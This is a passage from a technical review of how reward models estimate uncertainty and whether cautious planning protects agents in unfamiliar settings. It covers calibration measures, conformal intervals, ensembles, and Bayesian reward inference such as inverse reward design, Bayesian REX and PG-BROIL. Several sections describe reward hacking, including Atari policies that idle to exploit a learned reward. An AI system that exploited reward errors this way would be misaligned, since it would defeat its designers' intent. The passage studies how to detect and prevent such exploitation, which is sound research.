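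$$\frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2s^2}+\log s.$$

A larger s reduces the penalty for a wrong mean but increases the second term of the loss, so the loss is lowest when s matches the actual spread of the ratings. Lou and colleagues also estimate epistemic uncertainty by training three such models and taking the largest difference between their rewards.

Lou and colleagues also tried another loss, which draws a reward from the predicted Gaussian and penalises its squared distance from the rating. The average penalty is (μ − R)² + s², which is lowest at s = 0 however much the raters disagree. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer had shown in 2018 that squared error has this effect on a predicted Gaussian. The version Lou and colleagues trained with squared error was more accurate than their other version on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. It may therefore be the better reward model, but its higher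 accuracy doesn't show that its s is a reliable measure of uncertainty.

Comparisons are less suitable than ratings for training a variance. The Bradley-Terry model already treats each choice as a weighted coin toss, so it accounts for randomness in the judgements without any noise in the reward. *RewardUQ* explains that adding Gaussian noise to the rewards pulls the predicted preference towards 50 percent. A smaller margin between the rewards has the same effect. For example, a margin of 2, with noise in the difference that has a standard deviation of 2.8, gives about the same 73 percent preference as a margin of 1 without noise. No number of repeated judgements on that one pair could distinguish the two cases.

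A reward model can predict quantiles of the ratings instead of assuming that ratings follow a Gaussian. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a head to output several quantiles using the *pinball loss*. For the 90 percent quantile, the loss grows by 0.9 for each unit the prediction is below the rating and by 0.1 for each unit it is above. On average, this loss is lowest when 90 percent of ratings fall below the prediction. The median serves as the reward, and the distance between high and low quantiles indicates the spread.

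Trained quantiles can be wrong, so Pan and colleagues adjust the intervals with *conformal prediction*, which uses a held-out set of rated responses. The quantiles divide the reward scale into bands that should each contain the same share of ratings. For each held-out response, the procedure finds the narrowest band, then the narrowest block of two neighbouring bands, and so on, until the block contains the actual rating. It records the number of bands in that block. With 999 held-out responses and a target of 90 percent, it takes the 900th smallest of these numbers. The interval for a new response is its narrowest block of that many bands.

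The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new response comes from the same source as the other 999, its number is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the interval contains the true rating with at least 90 percent probability. This holds even if the quantiles are poor, but the intervals will then be wide.

But the 90 percent is an average over responses, so the intervals could contain the rating nearly always on easy prompts and much less often on hard ones. Pan and colleagues prove a version for individual responses, but it holds only as the held-out set grows without limit, and only if the learned quantiles approach the true ones. Both versions also require new responses to be *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change the statistics. Pan and colleagues draw the held-out set from the training distribution, but the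 problem they want to solve is that an optimised policy leaves that distribution. If a robot's reward model were calibrated on ground without lava, its intervals could contain 90 percent of the ratings there and none of the ratings in lava.

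## Is the uncertainty high where the reward model is wrong?

An uncertainty estimate can warn an agent about a bad reward only if it tends to be larger where the reward model is wrong. Researchers who design cautious agents often take this for granted. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, formally assumes that the error in the reward can't exceed a limit that depends on the uncertainty. Evaluations of reward models rarely test this directly. Most report calibration, but even a perfectly calibrated model may not be more uncertain where it is wrong.

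### Calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy that LeVine and colleagues used on translated texts. With n predictions sorted into M bins, and in the notation of Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*,

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

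where conf is the average confidence in bin Bₘ and acc is the share of correct predictions. Suppose a reward model judges 100 pairs of responses. On 60 of them its confidence averages 90 percent and it is right 48 times, which is 80 percent. On the other 40 its confidence averages 60 percent and it is right 26 times, which is 65 percent. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percent.

Suppose the robot's reward model judges 1,000 pairs of walks, with 86 percent confidence in each judgment. It is right on 810 of the 900 pairs without lava, but on only 50 of the 100 pairs with lava. Its overall accuracy is therefore 86 percent, the same as its confidence, so its ECE is 0. A second model gives the same answers, but with 90 percent confidence on the pairs without lava and 50 percent on the pairs with it. Its ECE is also 0, but its confidence is lower where it is wrong more often.

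The *Brier score* does distinguish the two models. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The constant model scores 0.120 and the other scores 0.106. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models as judges, relies mainly on the Brier score and a similar measure for this reason, and adds that ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins.

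An ECE can also be low because researchers fitted the confidences to data from the same benchmark. *WildReward* (2026) used half of the data from part of RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, to fit a two-parameter curve from score differences to confidence, and reports an ECE of 2.76 percent on the other half. This shows that the confidences are right on average for more pairs of the same kind. But the ECE would still have been close to zero if the score differences had contained no information, because the fit would have given every pair the average accuracy as its confidence.

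Calibration can be hard to measure on pairwise data. If a dataset always lists the preferred response first, "first" is always the correct label. The first response is then preferred in 100 percent of the pairs where a model gives it a 70 percent chance, however well calibrated the model is. *RewardUQ* avoids this by entering every pair in both orders. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always lists the preferred item second, so its calibration plots can show only half of the probability range. In its control tasks, two Bayesian methods, PreferenceEKF and LLMCMC, had the lowest calibration error of five methods. That ranking pools all tasks, so it doesn't show whether either method was less confident on the pairs it got wrong.

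### An early test on summaries

Gleave and Irving (2022) measured calibration and the link between uncertainty and error separately in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They trained reward models on 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on another 50,719. For an out-of-distribution test, they used 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles. The reward models were based on small versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

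Each ensemble member started as a copy of the same pretrained model with a new, random final layer, and training adjusted the whole network. For each member separately, every comparison had an equal chance of getting a weight of 2 or 0, so the members learned from different random subsets, each containing about half of the data.

The ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated on the Reddit test data and on the news summaries, and calibration improved with more data and larger models. But the news summaries were barely harder than the Reddit ones. The 417-million-parameter model agreed with people on 61.4 percent of news pairs and 61.8 percent of Reddit pairs, and the largest model did no worse on news than on Reddit. Good calibration on the news summaries is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on inputs where a reward model fails.

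To test whether uncertainty was linked to error, the researchers needed the true preference probability for each pair, which they couldn't learn from a single human choice. They therefore trained one reward model, the *oracle*, on all the human comparisons and treated its probabilities as the truth. They sampled random labels from those probabilities and trained an ensemble on some of them. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and the error on a pair was the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. The epistemic uncertainty was the variance of the ensemble members' predicted probabilities.

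Gleave and Irving then ranked all pairs by uncertainty and by error, and correlated the two rankings. This *Spearman correlation* is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, the best result in the study. Giving members different data made no significant difference. At 0.36, uncertainty accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in the error ranking. If the relationship were roughly Gaussian, a pair with above-average uncertainty would have an above-average error about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an estimate unrelated to error.

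Even this result could be too favourable. The oracle is a reward model trained on the same human comparisons, so any mistake it shares with the ensemble is not counted as an error.

Active learning gave no benefit either. The 417-million-parameter model was limited to 4,096 labels. For each label, the procedure drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one that seemed most informative. Three selection rules did no better than random selection, to within the statistical error of five runs: picking the comparison with a predicted preference closest to 50 percent, picking the one on which ensemble members disagreed most, and *Thompson sampling*, which follows the reward estimates of one randomly chosen member.

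Gleave and Irving suspect that the first method failed because it favours noisy near-ties. Ensemble disagreement should have avoided that problem, and they attribute its failure largely to its weak link with error. They also acknowledge two other possible explanations: summarisation is a narrow task in which most pairs may be about equally informative, and the algorithm could only choose among existing pairs instead of generating better ones.

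### Four methods on one benchmark

*RewardUQ* is a broader comparison with more recent models. It tests the 20-head ensemble, the ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout with DPO, and the Bayesian linear head. The researchers built them on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on Skywork-Reward-V2 models with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu (273,000). The test set was RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning.

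The study calls a prediction confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap. If A is the accuracy, and CT and CF are the shares of all pairs that are confident and right and confident and wrong, the ranking score is

$$\frac{CT}{A+0.2\,(1-A)}-\frac{CF}{(1-A)+0.2\,A}.$$

A model that is right on 80 percent of pairs, with CT at 60 percent and CF at 6 percent, scores 0.71 − 0.17 = 0.55. If its intervals had no width, it would be confident about every pair and score only 0.40, so the measure rewards useful uncertainty. But it also rewards accuracy. A model that is right on 90 percent of pairs and has intervals of no width scores 0.62, more than the 80 percent model with its informative intervals.

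The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but scored below the 20-head ensemble after training on UltraFeedback. Model size and starting model mattered more than the method. Methods with a frozen backbone did much better on Skywork models than on plain Qwen3 models, where LoRA ensembles and dropout beat them. The gains shrank at larger sizes. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence because, as models grew, the share of confident correct predictions rose faster than the share of confident mistakes fell.

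The expected calibration error (ECE) was usually below 10 percent for all methods. The study also measures how far the actual preference rate falls outside the predicted range, averaged over bins. This bound error was usually below 4 percent, but it rose sharply for the 20-head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Wide ranges make a low bound error easy to achieve, since a model that always gave a range from 0 to 100 percent would have a bound error of zero.

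These calibration figures apply only to RewardBench. The study trained no policies on its rewards. According to the paper, this was deliberate, to keep the quality of the uncertainty estimates separate from the effects of reinforcement learning. The results therefore can't show how the estimates behave on responses that an optimiser has selected for their high reward.

### Keeping the least uncertain predictions

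Another way to test an uncertainty estimate is to discard the most uncertain predictions and check whether the rest are more accurate. Lou and colleagues did this with 2,000 prompts from held-out validation data, and accuracy was higher when they kept only low-uncertainty examples. This is evidence that uncertainty is linked to error on data similar to the training data.

On RewardBench, they tested whether a head that predicts a spread ranks responses better, not whether the spread is high where the reward model is wrong. They trained three kinds of head on top of two existing 8-billion-parameter reward models.

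| Reward model | Based on Skywork-RM | Based on Fsfairx-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| New head, single score | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| New head with spread, squared error | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| New head with spread, maximum likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |

Lou and colleagues ran their uncertainty experiments with the maximum-likelihood head rather than the top-scoring squared-error head, whose spread shrinks almost to nothing. The maximum-likelihood head scored slightly below a head with no uncertainty estimate. The paper's best accuracy and its uncertainty results therefore come from different models.

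The out-of-distribution test is weak. Its unfamiliar inputs are multiplications of random numbers, such as 233 × 6124. Both the predicted spread and the disagreement between three models were much larger on these than on ordinary chat prompts. But the three multiplications listed in the appendix all have correct answers, so the test shows that uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, not that it rises on mistakes. The multiplications also look nothing like chat prompts, whereas a misleading response from an optimised policy may look normal.

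The researchers also used the estimates in training. In repeated rounds of DPO, the reward model did badly when they used all the training pairs it had judged, but beat a reward model better matched to the policy when they kept only the less uncertain half. With reinforcement learning, the trained model won 60.2 percent of GPT-4-judged comparisons against its starting point when the researchers ignored uncertainty, and more when they penalised highly uncertain responses. The gains suggest the estimates were useful, but removing a random half of the pairs would have been a better control than keeping them all.

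Pan and colleagues compared their conformal quantile method, UARM, with alternatives that included dropout, ensembles and other conformal methods, using three datasets of human or automated ratings. For each method, they kept the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured R², the share of the variance in the ratings that the predicted rewards explain. UARM had the highest R² on all three datasets, with 0.543 on HelpSteer (against 0.527 for the best alternative), 0.794 on UltraFeedback (against 0.770) and 0.985 on PKU-SafeRLHF (against 0.955).

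Every method selected its own half, so the methods were tested on different responses. By definition, R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the ratings, which makes it possible to recover that variance from the published figures. For UltraFeedback:

| Method | R² | Mean squared error | Implied variance of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.563 | 1.481 | 3.4 |
| Ensemble | 0.632 | 0.473 | 1.3 |
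| Clear | 0.770 | 0.432 | 1.9 |
| UARM | 0.794 | 0.383 | 1.9 |

The half of the responses that the ensemble selected had 68 percent less squared error than a random half, largely because their ratings were similar and therefore easy to predict. The unexplained share of the variance was only 16 percent lower. UARM and Clear, another conformal method, selected halves with almost the same variance, so differences in variance don't explain UARM's small lead. But that lead may not come from a better uncertainty ranking, because the methods also predict different rewards, and a better predictor would score higher even with the same ranking.

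In the abstract, Pan and colleagues also claim that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment. They report no results for a trained policy, however, and leave a broader evaluation of reinforcement learning to future work. The experiment also doesn't cover distribution shift, because the test responses come from the same datasets as the training responses.

### Deliberately shifted data

Conformal intervals depend on the held-out data resembling the new data. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) tested a conformal method under distribution shift outside reward modelling, using it to decide whether a language model should answer a maths question or abstain, so that the error rate stays below a target. When the method was calibrated on an easier dataset and applied to a harder one, two of the three models made errors at several times the target rate. Calibrating on the harder dataset and applying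 the method to the easier one led to too many abstentions. Recalibrating on 25 labelled questions from the new dataset brought the error rate back under control, although the models then answered fewer questions.

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) compared ordinary chat data from RewardBench with five specialised datasets from outside the training distribution. Two ensemble baselines gave about the same uncertainty on all of them, so they didn't detect the shift. The paper's own model, which predicts a distribution of rewards instead of a single number, did distinguish the unfamiliar datasets. This is surprising, because *RewardUQ* classes the method among those that estimate aleatoric uncertainty. Because the test compares whole datasets, it doesn't show whether the uncertain responses within a dataset are the ones with wrong rewards.

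The choice of shifted inputs can also hide the failures that matter most. *Biased Dreams* (2026) studies agents that learn inside a neural network simulator, and selects the states with the highest ensemble disagreement as its out-of-distribution states. This is a sensible way to find unfamiliar states on which the ensemble members disagree, but it leaves out those on which they all agree.

If people's preferences change, a reward model's inputs may still look just like its training data. *PEARL* (2026) simulates this by flipping preferences after a reward model has learned them. Without further training, the model kept predicting rewards of 0.9 to 1.0, while the observed reward averaged about 0.55 regardless of the prediction. The uncertainty estimate in *PEARL* rises after a flip only because the system keeps collecting feedback and raises the estimate when a prediction is wrong.

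*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result. Its system sends the pairs on which a reward model is most uncertain to a slower, more capable language model for a second judgement. On reward-model benchmarks, this worked significantly better than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs, which suggests that the reward model makes more mistakes where it is more uncertain. A weak correlation can be enough for this use, since the judge only needs to receive more mistakes than it would by chance. An agent that relies on uncertainty to avoid every badly overrated response needs a much stronger correlation.

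### Shared errors and shared representations

Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble failed because its members were too similar, having all started from one pretrained model. A simple calculation shows why that would matter. Suppose each member's error on a response is b + dₖ, where b is an error common to all members and dₖ is an independent deviation with mean 0 and variance σ². For K members,

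$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{error of the average reward})^2\big]=b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K},\qquad \mathbb{E}[u^2]=\sigma^2,$$

where u is the standard deviation of the members' rewards. The shared error b contributes to the first quantity but not to the second. For example, if five members value the robot's shortcut through lava at 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, their average is 5 and their standard deviation is 0.7. If the true value is −15, the error is 20, and nothing in their disagreement suggests it.

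Adding ensemble members doesn't solve this. Gleave and Irving speculate that thousands of members might give adequate estimates, since the correlation was still rising at 42. But more members only make the estimate of σ² more precise. If the members' predictions are Gaussian, 42 members already estimate σ² to within about 22 percent, so thousands more could improve the correlation only modestly.

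Shared errors may also be consistently too high or too low. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) trained a reward model to score partial solutions to maths problems with images. Its scores were too high on average, and more so on an unfamiliar dataset. If every member of an ensemble had the same upward bias, they could all give similar rewards that were far too high. Eisenstein and colleagues found that members of a language reward model ensemble can share errors that an optimiser exploits.

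Members that share a backbone can also miss the same features. In the robot example, the Bayesian linear head had an uncertainty of 0.1 for a metre of progress and 1 for a step in lava, because the backbone represented the two with separate features. Suppose instead that the vectors for lava and progress have the same length and are separated by an angle θ. The head has learned a weight of 1 for the progress direction and 0 for the direction at right angles to it. Its predicted reward and uncertainty for one step in lava are then

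$$r=\cos\theta,\qquad u=\sqrt{0.01\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta}.$$

| Angle between lava and progress | Predicted reward for a step in lava | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.10 |

As the representations become more similar, the predicted reward for lava rises and the uncertainty falls. At 0°, the backbone represents a step in lava and a metre of progress with the same vector, so the head gives them the same reward. The shortcut, with five metres of progress and two steps in lava, gets a predicted reward of 7 with an uncertainty of 0.7. The safe detour, with four metres of progress, gets 4 with an uncertainty of 0.4. A robot that subtracts β times the uncertainty from the predicted reward would still choose the shortcut for any β below 10, which is far above the values in *RewardUQ*. The shortcut's true reward, −15, is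 more than 31 standard deviations below the estimate.

A backbone can also represent differences that don't affect the reward. Suppose it has a separate feature for the colour of the ground, and all the ground in training was grey. The head would then be as uncertain about a step on harmless red ground as about a step in lava. Its uncertainty on red ground would be high even though its reward prediction was correct, which weakens the link between uncertainty and error.

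Both failures come from the backbone's inductive bias. The formula assigns high uncertainty to feature directions that the comparisons didn't cover, but the backbone determines which differences in the world are represented as different directions.

### Better and more varied backbones

If the problem lies in the backbone, using a better one, or several that fail on different inputs, might raise the uncertainty where the reward model is wrong. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several language models for this purpose.

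The robot example supports the idea in principle. Suppose five reward models have different backbones, and only one separates lava from progress. That model values the shortcut at 5, and the other four value it at 7. The standard deviation is 0.9, whereas five heads on a single backbone that confuses the two could all output 7. One backbone that separates them is enough to cause disagreement, but the disagreement is small compared with the error because none of the five models learned that lava is harmful.

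*RewardUQ* gives the best evidence that the choice of backbone matters in practice. Starting from Skywork models raised its ranking scores, especially for methods with frozen backbones. *RewardUQ* reports that these models were more accurate and also made more confident correct predictions, so higher accuracy alone doesn't explain the gain.

But that gain doesn't show that the uncertainty estimates work on unfamiliar inputs. The Skywork models had already learned from about 26 million comparisons, hundreds of times as many as UltraFeedback contains. They may do better because fewer of the test pairs are unfamiliar to them, rather than because they recognise unfamiliar pairs more reliably. Increasing model size alone doesn't clearly solve the problem either. In Gleave and Irving's experiment, the correlation rose only modestly with the number of parameters, and in *RewardUQ* the larger models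 were more overconfident.

There is even less evidence for varying the backbones. All the ensembles in *RewardUQ* share one pretrained model, as do Gleave and Irving's, so neither study measures how much separate pretraining would help. A direct test would compare shared and separate backbones of similar accuracy on deliberately shifted data, and correlate uncertainty with error across individual responses. Separately pretrained models would still learn their rewards from the same human comparisons. If those comparisons contain no lava, using different backbones can reveal the gap, but filling it requires new judgements or a correct prior assumption.

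## Does caution about uncertain rewards protect agents in unfamiliar environments?

An uncertainty estimate that reveals a gap in the training data, such as the missing lava, protects an agent only if it changes what the agent does. The usual method is to plan with many candidate reward functions at once and give extra weight to those that score a plan poorly. Researchers have tested this in gridworlds, video games and robot simulations, where the unfamiliar input is a new terrain or layout.

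### Treating the designer's reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a hand-written reward function, called the *proxy*. A designer typically tries out a reward in a few environments and adjusts it until the agent behaves well there. The proxy is therefore evidence about what the designer wants in those environments, but little evidence about what they want in others. If two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the training environment, the agent should treat them as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote down.

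The method first works out how an agent that optimises the proxy weights w̃ would behave in the training environment, and records the average feature counts φ̃ of its path. For the robot, these are metres of progress and steps in lava. It then assumes that designers tend to pick proxies that lead to good behaviour under the true weights w*:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big),$$

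where a higher β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives a posterior over the true weights:

$$P(w^*=w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

P(w) is the prior, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Calculating Z exactly would require solving a planning problem for each proxy, so the researchers approximate it in one of two ways. The first uses a random sample of proxies. The second treats the designer's proxy as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces, and applies inverse reinforcement learning.

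Suppose the robot's designer writes the lava-blind reward, with a weight of 1 for progress and 0 for lava. No path on the training ground touches lava, so the lava weight doesn't affect the exponential or Z, and its posterior equals its prior. The table assumes a prior with three possible lava weights.

| Lava weight | Probability | Shortcut (5 m, 2 steps in lava) | Detour (4 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
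| −10 | 10% | −15 | 4 |
| 0 | 40% | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 50% | 11 | 4 |
| Average | | 6 | 4 |
| Worst case | | −15 | 4 |

A robot that maximises the average reward takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average reward is the same as planning with the average weights, which ignores the uncertainty. Their agent instead draws a sample of weights from the posterior and takes the detour, because that path has the best worst-case reward under those weights.

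### Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a gridworld in which a robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. On the test maps, 5 percent of the cells were lava. They compared their agent with one that optimised the proxy literally, and measured the share of runs in which each entered lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. Another version tested reward hacking with two sensors whose readings matched for every cell in training. On the test maps, one sensor identified lava as grass and the other identified it as the target. The literal agent could mistake lava for its goal, while the cautious agent headed for a cell that both sensors identified as the target.

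Two harder versions had no lava feature. For each cell, the robot received 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, a linear regression on 1,000 examples of these three terrains predicted the reward directly from the 50 numbers. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label.

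The paper plots the rates without stating them. In the plots, the cautious agent entered lava less often than the literal one, and the version with raw numbers gave much the same result as the versions with a lava feature. Every method did much worse with the classifier. This is probably because the classifier can only label lava as dirt, grass or target, so much of the difference between lava and familiar terrain is lost before the reward is calculated. The same problem limits heads on a frozen backbone.

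Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If the robot saw only the colour of each cell, for instance, a linear function of colour would probably not represent the right rewards.

The requirement is somewhat weaker for a worst-case planner. The posterior must contain a reward function that ranks the dangerous plan below a safe one, but this doesn't have to be the true reward function. Any lava weight below −0.5 makes the shortcut worth less than the detour, so a candidate with a weight of −1 would protect the robot even if the true weight were −10. But if the lowest candidate weight were −0.4, the shortcut would be worth at least 4.2 and the robot would walk through the lava.

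The planner's sample has to include such a candidate too. With the prior in the table, there is a 12 percent chance that 20 random draws contain no weight of −10. This is harder with several unfamiliar terrains, because a single draw shows the full danger of a path across them only if it has bad weights for all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that taking the worst weights separately at each step was much more robust. The drawback is extra pessimism, since the worst weights at different steps may come from different reward functions.

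### The choice of a safe baseline

A worst-case planner's choice also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose a programmer counts steps in lava relative to two, so that the shortcut has a lava count of 0 and the detour has −2. Under every lava weight, the two plans' rewards differ by the same amount as before, so a robot that maximises the average would make the same choice. The shortcut is now worth 5 under all three weights, while the detour is worth 24, 4 or −2. A worst-case planner would therefore switch to the shortcut, because the new scale treats two steps in lava as the safe baseline.

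Any method that learns from comparisons faces this choice, because the Bradley-Terry model determines only differences between rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three baselines:

- The starting state has the same value under every candidate, so the robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain.
- The average features of the training behaviour have a value of zero, so the robot tries to reproduce what it would have done in training.
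- Each path competes with all the other available paths under the same weights.

The training behaviour worked best as the baseline. The researchers think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so a similar path usually existed. They expect the best baseline to vary between situations. For example, on a map without dirt or grass, the robot would have no familiar behaviour to reproduce.

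### Learning the candidates from ranked demonstrations

Inverse reward design needs a handwritten reward and must solve planning problems during inference, which limits it to small environments. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which has neither requirement. It learns a posterior over rewards from ranked demonstrations of Atari games.

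A network first learns to compress each game state into 64 numbers. Its training tasks include predicting the player's action, predicting the next state, estimating the time between two states and matching the rankings. The researchers then freeze the network and make the reward a weighted sum of the 64 numbers. They sample the weights with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a random change to the weights and is more likely to accept it if the change explains the rankings better.

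Because the reward is linear, a trajectory's total reward is wᵀΦ, where Φ is the sum of the trajectory's features. Φ only has to be calculated once per demonstration, and evaluating each newly proposed w then takes only a few multiplications. With 66 comparisons, a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would have needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor to produce one sample.

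Bayesian REX agents, trained on the posterior's average reward, beat the best demonstration in all five games tested. In three games they also beat T-REX, an earlier method that learns a single reward function from the same demonstrations. In *Breakout*, Bayesian REX scored 391, T-REX 221 and the best demonstration 32. The Bayesian REX agents maximised average reward, so their scores are not evidence that caution helps.

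### Policies that exploit the reward

The posterior can also help people check a policy before they use it. Brown and colleagues calculated each policy's average return over the sampled reward functions and a lower bound that the return exceeds under 95 percent of them. They noticed that a learned reward might give a small positive amount for every step, which would favour long games over well-played ones. To test this, they wrote policies that never take a useful action. Such a policy lasts in *Beam Rider*, a shooting game, until the emulator stops it after 99,994 steps, and in *Breakout* it never releases the ball.

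| Game | Policy | Average predicted return | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Rider* | Best ordinary policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| *Beam Rider* | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| *Breakout* | Weakest ordinary policy | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| *Breakout* | Best ordinary policy | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| *Breakout* | Trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| *Breakout* | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

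The ordinary policies came from an agent trained on the true score. In *Beam Rider*, the idle policy earned about one-nineteenth as much predicted reward per step as the best ordinary policy, but it lasted 34 times as long, so its average predicted return was higher. The idle policy was easy to detect using the lower bound.

In *Breakout*, the lower bound was misleading. It ranked the policy that scored 401 far below all the others, and the idle policy above the weakest ordinary one. Brown and colleagues suggest that the strong policy was out-of-distribution. No demonstration had reached the top layers of bricks, so the rankings did not rule out that a player should hit only the lower layers. The policy therefore received a poor lower bound for behaviour that was good but new. The same problem could affect any agent that plays much better than its demonstrators.

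In a further test on eight human demonstrations, the average return ranked the demonstrations correctly in both games, and the lower bound gave the same ranking. The *Beam Rider* demonstrations included one by a player who moved and fired but tried not to hit any enemies.

### Combining the average and the worst case

A planner can also weigh average performance against the worst cases. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) proposes the objective

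$$\max_\pi\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[v(\pi,R)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[v(\pi,R)\big],$$

where v(π,R) is the expected return of policy π under the reward function R. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return over the worst 1 − α of the posterior. With α at 0.9, the CVaR of the robot's shortcut is −15, and the robot takes the detour unless λ is above 0.90. With α at 0.8, the CVaR is the average of −15 and 5, which is −5, and the threshold for λ falls to 0.82.

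The 2020 paper reports better overall performance than either purely worst-case or purely average planning, but its method works only with discrete states and known dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to continuous control. Its algorithm, PG-BROIL, scores every batch of behaviour under all the sampled reward functions, then gives extra weight in the next policy update to the functions under which the current policy does worst. This takes more computation but no additional experience in the environment.

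One of their experiments closely resembles the lava problem. A simulated two-joint arm had to reach a target on a table that also contained a region of unknown value. The reward model learned from five comparisons, and none of the demonstrations entered that region or had a target near it. The researchers then trained and tested policies on new layouts, where the region sometimes lay between the arm and the target. In the posterior, the weight for the target was always strongly positive, while the weight for the region ranged from −1 to 1. The table shows averages for episodes of 200 steps.

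| Reward used by the policy | Steps in the unknown region | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Single best-fitting reward | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Posterior average (Bayesian REX) | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Average and CVaR (PG-BROIL) | 1.7 | 102.0 |

Bayesian REX and PG-BROIL used the same posterior, so caution explains the difference in how often they entered the region. Their times at the target don't differ meaningfully, because both varied by more than 60 steps between episodes. Caution did little harm here, since the arm could usually reach the target by another route. But the researchers had given the reward function a ready-made feature for the region, so the experiment tests whether a planner responds well to known uncertainty, not whether a network would detect an unfamiliar object.

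Caution can even make an agent more active. In another task, a robot had to collect rubbish in a white area and avoid its grey borders, with only three comparisons to learn from. The best-fitting reward gave a small bonus for being in the white area, even if the robot collected nothing. Many other candidate rewards gave the white area a negative weight, so a cautious robot couldn't rely on that bonus. With PG-BROIL, the robot collected 8.4 pieces of rubbish per episode, compared with 2.6 using the best-fitting reward and 1.6 using the posterior average. In the Atari game *Boxing*, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and no other method scored above 1.7.

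These last two results are for the best value of λ, which was 0.8 for the rubbish and 0.3 for *Boxing*. The arm used 0.15. Choosing λ by its results requires knowledge of the true reward, which an agent in a new environment lacks. In a navigation task, the extreme setting, λ = 0, was less safe than λ = 0.2. It made training unstable, and the resulting policy had worse average return and CVaR.

### Conflicting sources of reward

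Sometimes the uncertainty arises because sources of evidence about the reward disagree. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. One method infers a reward function from her words and another infers a conflicting one from her choices, both with high confidence. Multiplying the two likelihoods, the Bayesian way to combine independent evidence, works badly if one method rests on a false assumption. Every candidate reward function is then very unlikely according to one source, and the normalised result may be meaningless.

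Krasheninnikov and colleagues' alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines the behaviours that two reward functions produce instead of combining their weights. It simulates trajectories, some from an agent optimising the first reward function and the rest from an agent optimising the second, in random proportions. Inverse reinforcement learning then finds one reward function that explains the whole set. Repeating this with different proportions produces a distribution of candidate reward functions. They prove that optimising any candidate in the environment where the inference took place gives at least as much true reward as optimising the worse of the two original reward functions.

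They don't plan for the worst case. Their agent avoids actions that would prevent it from satisfying some of the candidates later:

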